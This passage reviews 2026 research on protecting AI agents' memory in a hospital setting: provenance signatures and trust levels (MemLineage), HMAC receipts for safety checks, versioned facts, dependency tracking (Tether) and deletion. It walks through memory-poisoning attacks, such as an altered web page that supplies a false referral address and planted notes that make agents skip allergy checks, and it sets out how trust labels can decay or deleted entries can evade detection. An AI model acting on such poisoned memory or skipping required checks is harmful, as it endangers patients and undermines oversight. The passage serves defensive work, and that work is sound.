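Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system with checks at writing, retrieval and action. It handles each entry as follows:

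1. It identifies the writer. Every user, agent and tool that may write to the memory has its own signing key.
2. It hashes the original data behind the entry, and also the model's input at the time of writing.
3. It lists the entry's parents, which are the earlier entries that the model had in view, and gives the entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page).
4. It signs all of this with the writer's key, so nobody without the key can change the text or the trust level unnoticed.
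5. It adds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature to an append-only log, built as a Merkle tree.
6. At retrieval, it checks the signature and the log, drops any entry that fails, and attaches the trust level to the text that the model reads.
7. Before a sensitive action, a gate finds the entries that mention the action's details and looks up their trust levels.

The parents form a graph that shows which entries came from which. Each link from a parent $p$ to a new entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the entry. The new entry's trust level is

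$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \mathrm{trust}(p).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so an entry is only as trusted as the least trusted parent that clearly influenced it. The simplest option is to give every parent a weight of 1, but a second language model can estimate the weights instead.

Suppose an outsider alters a web page to show a false address for referrals to a heart clinic. The agent reads the page and saves it as an entry with trust level 3. The next day, it writes a summary of local referral options and signs it with its own key. A plain signature check would accept the summary because the agent did write it. MemLineage lists the saved page as a parent of the summary, so the summary also gets level 3.

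Three weeks later, a nurse asks the agent to refer a patient. The agent retrieves only the summary and proposes sending the patient's records to the false address. The gate finds the address in a level 3 entry and either blocks the message or asks the nurse to confirm it. If the nurse had asked only for the clinic's opening hours, the agent could have answered from the same summary.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries if every link has a weight above a threshold $\tau$. If no parent's weight reaches $\tau$, the new entry counts as trusted, which is the wrong default for a security check. In one example, the weights fall with each rewriting from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With $\tau = 0.3$, the fifth summary loses its label and can justify any action. The same happens if the agent saves a summary without listing its parent. A stricter setting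 refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a user's direct instruction from an earlier session until the user confirms it. For a hospital, it is probably worth accepting that inconvenience and giving every parent a weight of 1.

The system also assumes that the language model, the host computer and all signing keys are intact. An attacker who controls the host can sign anything.

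### Tests of MemLineage

The main test used three scripted attacks. The first used an entry from an unregistered writer, the second used a harmful entry that arrived through an authorised route, and the third used harmful material that the agent had summarised itself. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures and a log stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three. No language model took part and every run gave the same result, so the lack of successful attacks against MemLineage shows that the program follows its rules, but it isn't a measured error rate.

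The tests with live models are more informative but small. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so in the same number of trials. A third model never attempted the action, even without a defence. Zero failures in 20 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

Ouyang and Hou also tried six combinations of a banking task and an attack, using an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With blocking alone, the agent finished the user's task in only two of the six. It finished four when the gate could replace a suspicious payment detail with one from a trusted bill. However, the benchmark's answers supplied those trusted details, and a real hospital would need an equally reliable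 source.

MemLineage allowed all four harmless scripted tasks. A cruder defence that withheld memory entirely also stopped the attacks, but it failed all four.

Writing an entry took about 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72. A call to a large language model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the delay is negligible unless a second model estimates the weights, which adds a call for every entry. Producing log proofs may become too slow as the log grows. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, the time per proof rose 18-fold, from 16 to 299 microseconds, as the log grew 16-fold, although they write that it grows with the logarithm of the log's size. At the measured rate, a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Storing the tree's intermediate hashes should fix this.

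### Receipts for completed checks

A gate on sensitive actions may have nothing to examine if a false note causes the agent to skip an action. For example, the agent might not check a patient's allergies if its memory contains a false note that it already has. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes comparing such notes with a separate record of what the agent did.

The record is a chain of receipts. Trusted code carries out the agent's actions and adds a receipt whenever it runs a safety check. Receipt $i$ contains the action $a_i$, its subject $x_i$, a step number $s_i$ and a code

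$$m_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1}).$$

HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the secret key $k$ can compute. Each code depends on the one before, so changing an earlier receipt breaks the chain. If the agent proposes to skip the allergy check for a patient, the software verifies the chain and looks for a receipt for that check and patient, without reading the wording of the note. If it finds none, it runs the check.

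Rahman and Kim tested this on three kinds of task: adding a medical record, answering a question and making a purchase. An authorised program had planted false claims, worded like ordinary notes, in the agent's memory. The table gives the share of attacks that made the agent skip a required check, and the share of justified skips that each defence preserved.

| Defence | Attacks that worked, GPT-4o | Attacks that worked, Llama-3.1-8B | Justified skips preserved, GPT-4o |
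|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Detector of unusual notes | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures on notes | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always repeat the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Receipts | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signatures made no real difference, because the program that planted the claims was allowed to write and sign notes. The zeros for receipts follow almost directly from the design, since the software overrides the model whenever a receipt is missing, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works. Rahman and Kim conclude that stronger models are easier to fool, but three models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend.

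The guarantee depends on the secrecy of the key and the integrity of the code that writes receipts, and it covers only the decisions that the hospital has connected to the check. In the published format, a receipt records that a check ran but not its result, so a failed allergy check could justify skipping the next one. Receipts also don't expire, even though a patient can develop a new allergy. The hospital should add the result and an expiry date. If outside auditors need to verify the receipts, it should also use digital signatures, because anyone who can verify an HMAC can also forge one.

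The software verified the whole chain of receipts each time, so checking took longer as the chain grew, from about 1.5 milliseconds for 1,000 receipts to 150 milliseconds for 100,000. Rahman and Kim suggest recording which receipt was last verified and checking only the new ones.

### Values that newer ones have replaced

A signature shows who wrote an entry and a receipt shows that something happened, but neither shows that the entry is still correct. Suppose an agent notes in March that a child weighs 18 kg, and by November the child weighs 21 kg. The March entry is authentic and was true when written, but a nurse who uses it in November will calculate the wrong dose.

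*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a store that keeps one current value for each fact and links it to the values it replaced. When new information arrives, a language model chooses one of six operations: accept the new value as a replacement, reject the old value as an error, withdraw a value, record a conflict, settle a conflict, or add support without changing anything. The software keeps the old values, so it can restore one if a replacement turns out to be wrong.

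In controlled tests, the method always gave an object's current location after eight changes, while a model that had to work out the order from retrieved notes was right 25% of the time. But on 78 questions about facts that had changed during long, ordinary conversations, an agent that read only the stored current values was right 52.6% of the time and gave an outdated answer 33.3% of the time. The small model that extracted facts had missed updates that people mentioned in passing.

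The same links worked better when the agent retrieved passages from the original chats and the software used the links to remove any that later passages had replaced. This cut outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.4% because the software also removed some passages the agent needed.

Qin and Lu treat the value that arrived last as current, and they tested only updates that arrived in order. An old result that a laboratory sent late could replace a newer one. An attacker could also replace a true value by writing a false one. The hospital could reduce both risks by comparing measurement dates and refusing to let a less trusted source overwrite a value from a more trusted one.

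### Checks whose grounds have lapsed

An entry can also become wrong when something it depends on changes. Suppose the agent records that a dosing program passed its safety check. The program relies on version 4 of a table of drug limits. Later, the table's publisher withdraws version 4 in a notice that doesn't mention the program. The entry is now misleading, and the agent won't find the notice by searching for the program's name.

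Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called Tether in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. When the agent records that something passed a check, Tether also records the exact versions of what the check relied on. Before the agent reads the result later, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything along those links has failed or has a newer version, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent should check again.

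Tether was tested in long simulated conversations in which an agent had to decide which items to publish. Of 1,364 items that had become unsafe because something they relied on had failed, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 844, or 62%. An agent with Tether published four. The agent with Tether also made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Discarding every stored pass after any failure was equally safe for these items but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

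These results depend on the language model noticing and recording the links. When users described what an item relied on in a different conversation from the one in which the agent checked it, the share of such unsafe items published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on the order of the conversations. In these tests, the agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when Tether had recorded all of an item's links, but 40 of 81 when Tether had missed at least one. A smaller model that often failed to record links and failures published 30% of unsafe items even in the easier test.

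If a dependency is not recorded, an old pass stays in force, while an unnecessary dependency usually leads only to an extra check. The hospital should therefore take dependencies from its software inventory where it can, and repeat any check whose failure could harm a patient.

### A mistaken user, a mixed summary and a deleted entry

Suppose a nurse mistakenly tells the agent that a patient has no penicillin allergy. MemLineage gives the statement its highest trust level, and the gate will act on it. A record of origin can't correct an honest mistake. Receipts would help if the nurse wrongly claimed that the agent had already run the allergy check, since the agent would find no receipt and run the check.

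Keeping old values makes a mistake easier to undo once someone notices it. In Qin and Lu's tests, the system restored the earlier value after every error it had recorded, while a version that deleted old values never did. When two reports conflicted, the system kept both until a later check resolved the conflict, and then answered correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that simply kept both reports. The hospital's agent should likewise flag a conflict between the nurse's statement and the patient's record. It should also save the statement as the nurse's report, not as a fact. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

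Now suppose the agent's summary combines the hospital's own directory with the altered web page. Under MemLineage's rule, the whole summary becomes untrusted, including the correct addresses from the directory. A gate that blocks every action influenced by it will block many good ones. Ouyang and Hou's gate can instead check each detail separately, for example by requiring that a recipient's address come from an approved directory. In 13 scripted cases with mixed sources, the cruder rule allowed none of the intended actions. Checking each detail allowed nine and still blocked every value from the attacker.

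Estimated weights can cause the opposite problem, where untrusted content is treated as trusted. If the web page has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, the page no longer affects the summary's trust level, so the false address counts as trusted. The agent can avoid much of this problem by summarising trusted and untrusted sources separately.

Finally, suppose someone deletes a correct note about a penicillin allergy. Ouyang and Hou keep the deleted entry's hash in the log and add a marker for every authorised deletion, so an entry that disappears without a marker can be detected. However, the retrieval check examines only the entries it receives, so it won't detect a missing one. The hospital must periodically compare the whole store with the log, and it needs a backup because a hash can't restore the text.

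The effect of a deletion also depends on how a system treats missing information. If someone deletes the notice that withdrew the drug table, Tether's rule finds no failure, and the dosing program's old pass becomes valid again. Deleting a receipt only makes the agent spend time repeating a check.

Some deletions are legitimate, for example when a patient asks the hospital to erase a note. Summaries based on the note may still contain its information, so the hospital needs the links between entries to find those summaries. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a cryptographic system that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. Deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the derived entries when the system's language model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. Summaries that cover fewer messages are therefore easier to correct,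 as well as less likely to mix sources.

### Memory stored as weights

Some systems store what they learn after deployment as numbers rather than written notes. Lin and colleagues describe one such system, MemT-1.0, in which each new piece of information changes a matrix while the trained weights stay fixed. An adapter that an agent retrains on its own experience raises similar problems.

The hospital can still hash and sign each saved state of such a memory and restore an earlier one. If it also keeps a signed log of the inputs in order, a checker can verify a state by recomputing it, as with training, provided the arithmetic is reproducible. The checker must also process the inputs the same way the system did. Lin and colleagues report that a model's decisions can differ when it reuses stored numbers instead of recomputing them from the same text.

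Tests of accuracy and leakage also apply here. The hospital could collect a day's inputs, update a copy overnight and test it before using it. Receipts work unchanged because they don't depend on how the memory stores information.

The checks on individual entries don't work on the matrix, because it blends all its inputs and has no separate entries whose signatures the software could verify at retrieval. Under MemLineage's rule, a single untrusted web page would make the whole matrix untrusted, and the gate would have to block every sensitive action based on it. The hospital could keep one matrix for trusted sources and another for everything else.

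Deleting one input is also difficult, because later changes may depend on it. The safest method is to restore a state saved before that input and replay the inputs that came after it. Results of safety checks should stay in ordinary records, where Tether can find them and mark them as unsettled.
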